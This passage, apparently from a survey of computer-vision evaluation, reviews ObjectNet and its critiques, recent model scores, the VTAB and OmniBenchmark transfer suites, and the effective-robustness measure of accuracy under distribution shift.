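An animation on the phone showed a box turning into the required position, with labels on its faces such as the front and top of the chair. The worker turned the real object to match and lined it up with an outline of the box on the screen. Most workers could get within about 20 degrees of the required position. Some held the object in place and others propped it up.

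Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000 after checking each one. They rejected 23% because workers without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen, and another 20% because they came from centres where many workers share a building and would have shown the same backgrounds. Checkers were told to be lenient so that they would not reject pictures just for being hard to recognise. Unlike in ImageNet-A, no network's mistakes influenced which photographs were included.

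ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid adjusting any model's weights on its images. Some later research on continual learning has not followed this rule. Barbu and colleagues thought that fine-tuning would only let networks learn the quirks of another dataset. They also put a one-pixel red border around every image so that people can tell if ObjectNet images have leaked into a training set. The border is meant to be removed just before testing.

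The ObjectNet paper reports results for six leading networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 classes the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap did not close. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet images right. Its accuracy was between 60% and 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, and below 5% for plates and pitchers. In a preliminary trial, seven annotators who named the objects in each scene were right about 95% of the time.

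To find out how much each control mattered, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, angles and rotations from best to worst for each class, then averaged over the classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for angles and 20 for rotations. They concluded that the controls explain most of the drop. However, ranking exaggerates such differences, because one option will rank first in each class even if the options don't differ. With roughly 40 photographs per class in each room and a network that is right 29% of the time, chance alone would put the best room 10 to 15 points ahead of the worst. The result for rooms may therefore be mostly noise. This objection does not apply to the overall drop, which does not depend on ranking.

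The ObjectNet paper made one exception to its rule against training on the dataset, to test whether a little training would remove the difficulty. It retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, using ObjectNet photographs of the classes shared with ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 points. The old features apparently did not separate the objects well, and a new classifier could make up for only part of that.

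### Borji's reanalysis

In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Ali Borji (2020) accepted that ObjectNet is hard but doubted the size of the reported drop in accuracy. He argued that Barbu and colleagues had confused recognition (naming an object that the picture clearly presents) with detection (finding objects in a scene that may hold many). Networks trained on ImageNet learn recognition, usually from close-ups of a single object. An ObjectNet photograph of a banana may also show a worktop, a kettle and a row of jars, and a network that answers "kettle" is marked wrong even though the kettle is there.

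Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20 to 30 points higher than in his own runs on the full photographs. His full-photograph scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he had not used test-time augmentation, in which a network classifies several altered copies of each picture. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

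If cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of a 40-to-45-point drop, some 25 to 35 points remain. Borji also estimated that, at best, cropping would gain the original networks 30 points, which would still leave a drop of at least 15. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) maintained that networks "still suffer drastically" on ObjectNet.

The objection holds, but it is less clear what the accuracy points recovered by cropping mean. Cropping removes competing objects, as Borji intended, but it also makes the target larger, which brings it closer to ImageNet's close-ups, and cuts away most of the room. Barbu and colleagues varied the room on purpose, along with two other factors, so some of what Borji counts as a confusion between tasks may be the effect they wanted to measure. They also describe their objects as well centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds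 as not very cluttered. Cropping does not change the position of the object or the angle of the camera, so the remaining drop is better evidence that these matter.

Borji found other problems while drawing the boxes. Some labels were wrong, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Some objects were almost impossible for a person to identify, and others could be identified only by reading the packaging. Several categories are easy to confuse, such as envelopes and letters. He also noted that the human score of 95% came from people naming whatever was in the scene, which is easier than giving the single label counted as correct. Neither people nor networks, therefore, can probably get a perfect score on ObjectNet.

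### Scores in 2025 and 2026

These early results are out of date. In August 2025 Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with the strongest public networks of the time, including Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2, which both learn from images paired with text. They trained a linear probe for each network on ImageNet-1k's training photographs alone and applied it unchanged to the other tests. The probe never trained on a rendition, although the network underneath may have. It has outputs only for ImageNet's classes, so its ObjectNet score can cover only the 113 classes that the two datasets share.

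Papers on newer models still report results on these tests. *Clipstral* (2026) introduces an image-and-text model from the French company Mistral and compares it with 13 others in zero-shot classification, using each model's best result across several image sizes. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test *IronViT*, a network from the carmaker Xpeng, on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, but not ObjectNet. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 lead in that comparison too.

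| Model | How tested | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ResNet-152 for ObjectNet) | Trained on ImageNet-1k | 36.1 | 2.2 | 29 |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe, 2025 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| Perception Encoder | Linear probe, 2025 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe, 2025 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot, 2026 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 86.8 |
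| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot, 2026 | 96.4 | 88.3 | 85.9 |
| Clipstral | Zero-shot, 2026 | 93.9 | 88.5 | 84.0 |

The zero-shot and linear-probe scores are not directly comparable. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 score higher zero-shot than with a linear probe on all three tests, by about four points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and about seven on ObjectNet. Part of this gap may come from the choice of image sizes. Another likely reason is that a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs is fitted to those photographs, while a class name isn't tied to any dataset. A zero-shot prompt can also describe the type of image, which is information a linear classifier doesn't receive. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for instance, uses "This is an artistic rendering of" followed by the class name for ImageNet-R, and "This is a photo of a" for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

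DINOv3 is the most surprising entry because it learned without captions. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 81.1% on ImageNet-R and 66.4% on ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues call DINOv3 the first self-supervised network to match networks trained with labels or text at classification. Size and web images are not enough by themselves, since Web-DINO, another self-supervised network with seven billion weights, trained on web images and scored 75.6% on ImageNet-R, 71.6% on ImageNet-A and 69.7% on ObjectNet.

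The original CLIP falls in between. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested a mid-sized version zero-shot and measured accuracies of 74.0% on ImageNet-R, 47.9% on ImageNet-A and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model, trained on 400 million captioned images, thus already handled ImageNet-R's renditions fairly well, but it misclassified about half the photographs in ImageNet-A.

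### What a nearly perfect score means

With a linear classifier, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 get 92.2% of ImageNet-R right. ResNet-50, a standard network in 2020, got 92.1% right on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, so the newer networks recognise drawings and toys about as well as it recognised photographs. On ImageNet-A, the best zero-shot score is slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their students. ObjectNet is the only one of the three on which networks still score clearly below people. Some of its labels are wrong and some of its objects are unrecognisable, so nobody knows how much of that gap a network could close.

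ImageNet-R was originally meant to test how well networks trained only on photographs could classify renditions such as drawings. With DeepAugment and AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues got a ResNet-50 to classify 46.8% of the renditions correctly, far below today's scores. The biggest changes since then have been in the training data and in the size and design of the networks. A score of 96% alone doesn't establish whether a model has become better at generalising from photographs to drawings or has trained on a great many cartoons.

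Models' ability to recognise known categories in unfamiliar form may still be incomplete. On ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes, DINOv3, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 have linear-probe scores of 71% to 72%, against 88% to 89% on ImageNet's own validation photographs. Some of that difference must come from dog breeds that a black-and-white sketch can't convey, but it also shows how much the choice of 200 distinctive classes raises scores on ImageNet-R. *Clipstral* adds a test on small details in very large photographs. Every model scored within ten points of chance on the full images, including those that do best in the table above.

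A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a network avoids ResNet-50's mistakes, but gives little information about how many mistakes of other kinds it makes.

Zero-shot scores matter most for measuring learning, because they involve no training on the test's images. Perception Encoder already classifies 96.5% of ImageNet-R correctly. A method that started from it and trained on the same 200 classes could add at most 3.5 points, and wrong or doubtful labels probably account for some of those. A network pre-trained only on ImageNet-21k, the usual starting point in continual learning, leaves more room for improvement.

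## New categories and new tasks: VTAB and OmniBenchmark

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet mostly test whether a network can recognise objects for which it already has labels. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) and OmniBenchmark introduce new labels, and some of VTAB's tasks don't involve naming objects. A classifier trained on ImageNet has no outputs for the new labels, so both benchmarks come with labelled training images. Their scores therefore depend on both pre-training and what a method learns from those images.

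### How VTAB works

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, define a good representation as one that can solve many varied, previously unseen tasks with as few labels as possible. (A representation is the set of features that a network computes.) They write the score of a method A as

score(A) = E over tasks T drawn from P of [accuracy on T of A(Dₜ)]

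where Dₜ is a small set of labelled examples from task T, A(Dₜ) is the classifier that the method produces from them, and E stands for the average. P is the range of possible tasks, which they describe informally as those "that a human can solve, from visual input alone". This excludes tasks that need outside knowledge, such as grouping objects by how their names are spelled.

Ideally a tester would draw new tasks every time, but real ones are expensive to collect. VTAB approximates the average with 19 hand-picked tasks in three groups:

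- seven natural tasks, which use ordinary photographs of things such as flowers, pets, textures, scenes and house numbers
- four specialised tasks, two with pictures of the ground from above and two with medical images
- eight structured tasks, mostly with artificial scenes, about the number, position, distance or orientation of objects

Every VTAB task is a classification task, so models predict distance by choosing a band, such as near or far. In the standard version, VTAB-1k, a method gets 1,000 labelled examples per task, 800 for training and 200 for choosing hyperparameters. The final score is the unweighted average of accuracy across the 19 tasks.

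If the tasks are fixed, researchers could end up building models that suit only those tasks. VTAB therefore forbids pre-training on images from any of its tasks, even without their labels, but allows all other data. Under this rule the test images are new to the model, but their categories may not be. For example, a network may be pre-trained on ImageNet-1k's 120 dog breeds and then tested on VTAB's pet-breed task.

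To check that people can do such tasks, Zhai and colleagues gave human raters 20 examples of each class for six of them, without explaining the tasks. The raters scored 99.0% at counting objects, 86.5% on satellite images and 63.1% on pet breeds. *The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Google Research's summary of the project, says people can solve all the tasks "relatively easily" after a few examples. That overstates the results, since the raters scored only 68.0% at spotting cancer in lymph-node tissue, where guessing gives 50%.

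### Pets, satellite images and counting

A test can be new in different ways, as one task from each group shows. The table gives accuracy with 1,000 labelled examples for versions of ResNet-50. The first column is for a network with no pre-training. The next two are for a network trained on ImageNet-1k's labels, first with a linear classifier on frozen features and then with fine-tuning. The last is for frozen features from a network trained on the same photographs without labels, by predicting how far each one had been rotated.

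| Task | No pre-training | ImageNet labels, frozen | ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | No labels, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 13.3 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 18.3 |
| Satellite land use | 84.8 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 86.6 |
| Counting objects | 38.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
| Judging distance | 54.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.9 |

The pets task has 37 breeds of cat and dog. Of the four that Zhai and colleagues name as examples, ImageNet-1k has classes for the Persian cat, Chihuahua and English setter, but not the Bengal cat. Frozen features from the network trained with ImageNet labels give 87.7%, and fine-tuning adds only 1.4 points. The network trained on the same dog photographs without labels gets 18.3% with frozen features and 49.0% with fine-tuning. Most of the ability to tell breeds apart therefore seems to come from ImageNet's breed labels, and the task mainly tests whether the network has retained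 it.

The satellite task, EuroSAT, has ten types of land use, including river, highway and industrial. Each image is 64 pixels wide and covers a square 640 metres across. The task is still to say what the picture shows, using everyday words, but hardly any ImageNet images look like these. ImageNet's labels also matter much less here. Frozen features from the network pre-trained without labels come within about five points of those from the network pre-trained with them, and a network with no pre-training reaches 84.8%.

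The counting and distance tasks use the same computer-generated scenes of simple shapes from the CLEVR dataset. The first task asks for the number of objects, and the second asks for the distance from the camera to the nearest object, sorted into six bands. Knowing what the objects are helps with neither task. On the distance task, the frozen ImageNet features do much worse than a network trained from random weights, though that network has the advantage that training can change all its weights.

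Zhai and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet's labels makes networks discard information that structured tasks need. A goldfish has the same label wherever it is in the picture, so a network can lower its training loss by producing similar features for a goldfish on the left and one on the right. Results on a task about a shape's horizontal position fit this explanation. Frozen features score 42.7%, fine-tuning raises that to 81.0%, and a network without pre-training scores 87.9%.

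### How much ImageNet pre-training helped

The following averages come from the published scores for individual tasks, again with 1,000 examples. The last column shows the same comparison when training settings were chosen from 100 random trials per task instead of four fixed combinations.

| Task group | No pre-training | Pre-trained on ImageNet labels | Gain in points | Gain after the wider search |
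|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 26.9 | 72.6 | 45.7 | 22.1 |
| Specialised | 65.8 | 82.2 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| Structured | 43.6 | 51.1 | 7.5 | 4.8 |

The groups rank in the same order in both comparisons, but the wider search roughly halves the gains for natural and specialised tasks. Much of the apparent benefit of pre-training came from pre-trained networks being easier to train well. On pet breeds, for example, better settings raised the accuracy of the network without pre-training from 13.3% to 48.0%.

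The gains from pre-training also varied widely within groups. Among the specialised tasks, pre-training added 39.4 points on Resisc45, a set of aerial photographs of things like tennis courts, ships and stadiums, but an average of only 8.7 on the other three. Among the structured tasks, it added 38.4 points on KITTI, where the network judges the distance to the nearest vehicle in pictures taken from a car. The other seven gained three points on average, and three of them got worse. Most of the KITTI gain came from poor settings for the network without pre-training, since it fell to 10.1 points after the wider search. The original gain is therefore weak evidence that familiar images, such as KITTI's ordinary road scenes, help even when the question is new.

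Low scores on structured tasks also need careful interpretation. With better settings, the ImageNet network's accuracy at counting rose from 41.8% to 78.8% on the same 1,000 examples. A network pre-trained with a self-supervised task as well as ImageNet's labels reached 96.4%. With all 70,000 training images, even a network with no pre-training counted correctly 99.7% of the time. Counting is therefore new to these networks but easy to learn, given enough examples or the right training. Pet breeds, by contrast, are hard to learn without pre-training. On the full set of 3,680 training pictures, the same design reached only 23.8% without it, compared with 91.9% with it.

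The benefit of pre-training varies so much between tasks that the choice of tasks affects which model wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared 32 models on all 19 tasks and found that rankings based on one group of tasks can differ from the overall ranking, so naming a winner from the average can mislead. Zhai and colleagues had tried seven other ways of combining the scores and found that the rankings mostly agreed. But their 18 models were easy to rank because they differed so widely, with some doing worse than no pre-training and others far better. They acknowledge that a small subset of tasks may be less reliable for comparing similar models.

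Zhai and colleagues also found that models often ranked differently on specialised and structured tasks depending on whether they were fine-tuned or their features were kept frozen. They called linear evaluation a poor proxy for how few examples a model needs. On the structured tasks, frozen ImageNet features averaged 38.6%, compared with 51.1% after fine-tuning. A test that uses only frozen features would therefore miss much of what VTAB was designed to measure.

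### OmniBenchmark's realms

OmniBenchmark keeps the task and the kind of image the same and varies only the categories. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Benchmarking Omni-Vision Representation through the Lens of Visual Realms* to test whether features work across the whole range of things people photograph. They divided this range into 21 realms, such as birds, plants, aircraft and consumer goods, with 7,372 categories and 1,074,346 images in total.

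OmniBenchmark starts with WordNet, the word database behind ImageNet, and adds 170,586 concepts from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. Wikidata records which concepts are types of which others, so a new kind of food, for example, could go under the right branch of WordNet. From the combined list, OmniBenchmark excludes offensive concepts, words that do not refer to anything visible, and any concept with narrower concepts beneath it. Each remaining concept needed at least 200 pictures from Flickr, because only about half the search results in a trial matched the concept, and each concept required 50 matching pictures for training and 50 for testing.

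A realm is a branch of this enlarged tree with at least 20 usable concepts. Zhang and colleagues left out any branch that lay inside another, so no concept belongs to two realms. They had criticised the suite of datasets used to test CLIP for repetition, since several of its datasets contain birds and accuracy on birds therefore counts more than once. They also left out people, for privacy, and chemical materials, because most of the pictures would be diagrams of formulas.

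Zhang and colleagues handled overlap with ImageNet differently, trying to remove shared images but keeping shared categories. They computed a difference hash for every picture, a short code that records whether neighbouring points in a shrunken copy get brighter or darker. They then deleted any picture whose code matched one in ImageNet-21k or in four other collections. This catches resized copies but can miss crops. Of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, 815 fall within the 21 realms. Zhang and colleagues count a realm as "seen" if it contains at least 20 ImageNet-1k classes and "unseen" otherwise. Nine realms are seen, and the 12 unseen realms can still contain up to 19 ImageNet-1k classes each.

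The test trains a separate linear classifier on frozen features for each realm. Networks larger than ResNet-50 did better on three seen realms (mammals, devices and consumer goods) but had almost no advantage on three unseen ones (plants, aircraft and military vehicles). Another comparison used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on Bamboo, a labelled collection 65 times the size of ImageNet-1k. Bamboo has 1,250 times as many plant pictures as ImageNet-1k, and the Bamboo network did 16.9 points better on plants. It has only eight times as many pictures of instrumentality (WordNet's term for tools, vehicles and other useful objects), and the gain there was 6.9 points. Both results suggest that features work best for categories that are common in pre-training, although the collections differ in other ways too.

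Pre-training can also remove information needed to recognise a new category. Most of the self-supervised networks in the study did worst on birds. Many such methods change the colours of a picture at random and train the network to give the original and the altered copy similar features. This discourages the network from using colour, which distinguishes several species of warbler.

### Are these categories outside ImageNet?

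*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced VTAB and OmniBenchmark to continual learning and describes both as having "large domain gaps with ImageNet". The class lists support this description for only some of the tasks.

The claim is weakest for VTAB's natural group. One of its seven tasks is CIFAR-100, a traditional benchmark in continual learning. Zhai and colleagues give apples, bottles, dinosaurs and bicycles as examples of CIFAR-100 classes, and ImageNet-1k has Granny Smith apples, several kinds of bottle, a triceratops and mountain bikes. The Pets dataset also overlaps heavily with ImageNet-1k. Incremental-learning studies usually use only five of VTAB's datasets, including Pets and Flowers but not CIFAR-100 or any structured task.

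The flowers task has 102 species, such as azalea, petunia and sunflower. Most are new to a network trained on ImageNet-1k, which has hardly any flowers, but ImageNet-21k has many. With about ten labelled photographs per species, a linear classifier on frozen features from an ImageNet-1k network got 82.9% right, and fine-tuning the network raised this to 88.4%. Features that help to separate dogs, insects and fruit apparently separate many flowers too.

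The medical tasks are much more clearly outside ImageNet. One involves grading eye disease from 0 to 4 in photographs of the retina, and neither the images nor the grades resemble anything in ImageNet-1k. Comparing class names isn't useful for the structured tasks, because a label such as "three objects" gives the number of objects in an image, not their category.

OmniBenchmark has many categories that ImageNet-1k lacks, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately limited it to natural photographs. It therefore differs from ImageNet-1k in its categories, but little in the appearance of its images. The difference in categories is smaller for a network trained on ImageNet-21k, because it and OmniBenchmark both draw on WordNet. The concepts added from Wikidata are the most likely to be new to such a network.

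A more precise approach measures how far each new category is from the old ones. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) uses WordNet to rank ImageNet-21k's categories by how far their meanings are from those of ImageNet-1k's classes. It takes five groups of 1,000 categories from this ranking, each more distant than the last, and trains a linear classifier on each group. This makes newness a matter of degree, but it works only for networks trained on ImageNet-1k, because a network trained on ImageNet-21k has already been trained on images from all five groups.

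### Frozen features in 2026

Some of these tasks are now nearly trivial for newer networks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets to train linear classifiers on the frozen features of 15 vision networks. The table compares four networks with about 307 million weights each. The first, a vision transformer (ViT), was trained on ImageNet-21k's labels. AIMv2 learned from 12 billion image-text pairs by generating pieces of the images and their captions.

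| Dataset | Classes | ViT | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 89.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Pets | 37 | 85.4 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| iWildCam | 182 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Odonnat and colleagues note that pre-training collections typically include the flowers and pets datasets, and VTAB's rule would disqualify a network trained on such a collection. EuroSAT is more informative, since the ViT learned mostly from ordinary photographs. A classifier using its frozen features still sorts satellite images into ten land uses with 96.5% accuracy, although it was trained on 21,600 images, far more than VTAB's 1,000. Evidently, a large change in appearance doesn't make a task hard when the classes are few and visually distinct.

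The last two datasets are far harder. iWildCam contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells given one of 1,139 genetic treatments. On RxRx1, the best of these four networks is right about one time in 20, which is still almost 60 times better than guessing, so the features contain some relevant information.

The low scores on iWildCam and RxRx1 have more than one cause. Both datasets deliberately use test images that differ from their training images. iWildCam's test images come from cameras in other places, and RxRx1's come from other laboratory experiments. A classifier can therefore fail because its training images were unrepresentative, even if the frozen features are good. RxRx1 also has more than 100 times as many classes as EuroSAT, and the differences between its classes may be barely visible.

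Part of the difficulty is where researchers take the features from. A transformer processes an image in a series of layers, each with several components, and a linear probe normally uses the output of the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues tried eight positions within each layer. On RxRx1, the best position raised DINOv2 from 4.8% to 10.2% and DINOv3 from 5.1% to 10.0%. So the networks had computed useful information about the cells that was harder to recover from the final output. The researchers picked the best position using the test results, so these figures are upper limits.

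Across the 18 datasets, the harder ones gained more points from a better position, with a correlation of 0.87. Odonnat and colleagues connect this to the distance between the pre-training data and the test. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because a network that already scores 99.7% on flowers can gain at most 0.3 points. The ViT shows the opposite pattern when gains are measured by the share of errors removed. The best position removed more than half of its errors on flowers but under 3% of those on RxRx1.

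## Effective robustness: comparing models of different accuracy

A high score on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R can mean that a network handles a change in the images unusually well, or only that it is a better classifier in general. Networks that do better on ImageNet's own photographs usually do better on its variants too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical networks. One scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted test, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second network scores one point higher on the shifted test, although its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests and the first network's drops by only five.

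Newer networks still have this problem. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images that change gradually, for example towards heavier snow or a stronger cartoon style. Larger models held up better, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with. However, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was less robust than the vision transformer DeiT3 despite being more accurate on ordinary images.

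### The accuracy line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames and artificial distortions. They plotted each network's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. If a test covered only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed ordinary accuracy on those classes. They fitted a line to the 78 standard networks, which were trained on ImageNet-1k without any technique meant to improve robustness.

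The points line up best after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy x with

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 1.39, 90% into 2.20 and 99% into 4.60. The scale stretches towards the top, where each extra percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. A straight line fitted on this scale cannot predict an accuracy above 100%.

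The line accounted for nearly all the variation between standard networks on ImageNet-V2, the replica of ImageNet's validation set (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet and 0.83 on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and several other kinds of data, using the probit, a transformation closely related to the logit. The r² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected equivalent. Old methods such as random forests fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, moved a model along the line but not off it.

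Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Suppose there are two classes, whose features centre on μ and −μ with random noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the probit is its inverse. Now let the shift shrink the signal by a factor α, multiply the noise by γ and push the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to θ, so the push has hardly any effect on the classifier. What remains is

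probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy)

which is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The derivation requires that the classifier be independent of Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that pre-training data might contain information about the shift, in which case a pre-trained model could end up above the line.

Real data also break the pattern in other ways. On ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter the photographs. Less accurate networks score close to chance, and above the bend each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Researchers therefore often leave ImageNet-A out of these comparisons. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from 50% (chance)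 to 95% on a new one. When they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an r² of only 0.44, but noise with the same statistical structure as the images raised it to 0.93.

The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test can even be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which models had to give up ordinary accuracy to do better on the shifted test. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce a negative relation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) deals with subpopulations of a dataset, where the relation can be curved. A fitted line therefore needs to be checked for each test before it is used.

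### Accuracy beyond the line

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Taori and colleagues write it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the ordinary and shifted accuracies of network f. The function β, which has nothing to do with the distance in the model above, converts ordinary accuracy to the logit scale, applies the line and converts the result back:

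logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

An illustrative line with w = 1 and b = −0.69 halves the ratio of right to wrong answers. A network with 80% ordinary accuracy has four right answers for every wrong one, so the line predicts a ratio of two to one on the shifted data, or 66.7% accuracy. At 90%, the ratio falls from nine to 4.5, which gives 81.8%. The imaginary network that scored 80% and 75% therefore has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. The one that scored 90% and 76% has 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points, despite its higher shifted score.

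Some papers use the term differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which gives 0.94 and 0.84 for the same two networks. The ranking is the same here, but the ratio still depends on ordinary accuracy. Two networks exactly on the illustrative line, with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90%, would get ratios of 0.83 and 0.91.

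The original definition also has a loophole. If a network on the line, with 80% ordinary accuracy and 66.7% shifted accuracy, is made to guess at random on half the images, its scores fall to about 40% and 33.3%, because with 1,000 classes the guesses are almost never right. The line predicts only 25% shifted accuracy for a network with 40% ordinary accuracy, so guessing raises effective robustness by 8.3 points while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a network's shifted accuracy when a technique is applied, which would be about −33 points in this example. They argue that a useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

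One network in their tests, trained against deliberately harmful changes to the pixels, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R but a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Most of its apparent benefit therefore reflects lower ordinary accuracy.

By this measure, most techniques for improving robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, though its effect was uneven. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images from JFT, a private Google collection, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below the line. On ImageNet-R, the best network with extra data was 29.1 points above the line.

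### Two networks with the same ImageNet score

Two of the frozen networks that Siméoni and colleagues compared in August 2025, AM-RADIOv2.5 and DINOv3, illustrate the idea. AM-RADIOv2.5 was trained to imitate several other networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. Both networks' scores come from a linear probe trained on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 68.4 |
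| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 |

DINOv3 leads AM-RADIOv2.5 by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by 10.6 on ObjectNet. If the line relating the two accuracies had a slope of 1 on the logit scale, a model that improved on AM-RADIOv2.5 by 0.4 points on ImageNet would gain about 0.8 on ObjectNet. With a slope of 2, it would gain 1.6. At least eight or nine points of DINOv3's ObjectNet lead are therefore a difference in effective robustness, although the exact figure would require a line fitted to ordinary accuracy on the 113 shared classes.

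DINOv3's lead depends on the kind of shift. It is 1.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 7.3 on ImageNet-R. The order of two networks can also reverse between benchmarks. Web-DINO scored 1.4 points lower than DINOv2 on ImageNet but 3.3 points higher on ObjectNet. The ImageNet score alone has become a poor guide to how these networks handle its variants. The reason is unclear from this comparison because AM-RADIOv2.5 and DINOv3 differ in both training method and data.

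### Where CLIP's advantage came from

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line on many tests. In 2021 its developers compared it with the networks that Taori and colleagues had tested, and found that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP lost about six points of accuracy, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet networks.

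Much of this advantage disappeared when the developers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, which left CLIP about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet networks. The features had not changed, so effective robustness depends on the classifier as well as the features. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where networks pre-trained on ImageNet were off the line when they classified images without further training, but back on it after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

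CLIP differed from earlier networks in at least five ways, any of which might have made it robust: it was trained on more images, on different images, with captions instead of labels, and with a loss that contrasts matching image-caption pairs with mismatched ones, and it used written class names at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

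They ruled out the number of images as an explanation because, in earlier results, training on random subsets of a dataset had lowered accuracy without moving a network off the line. To test the effect of captions, they needed a single set of images with both labels and natural text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one group of models on the text, as CLIP does, and another on the usual labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

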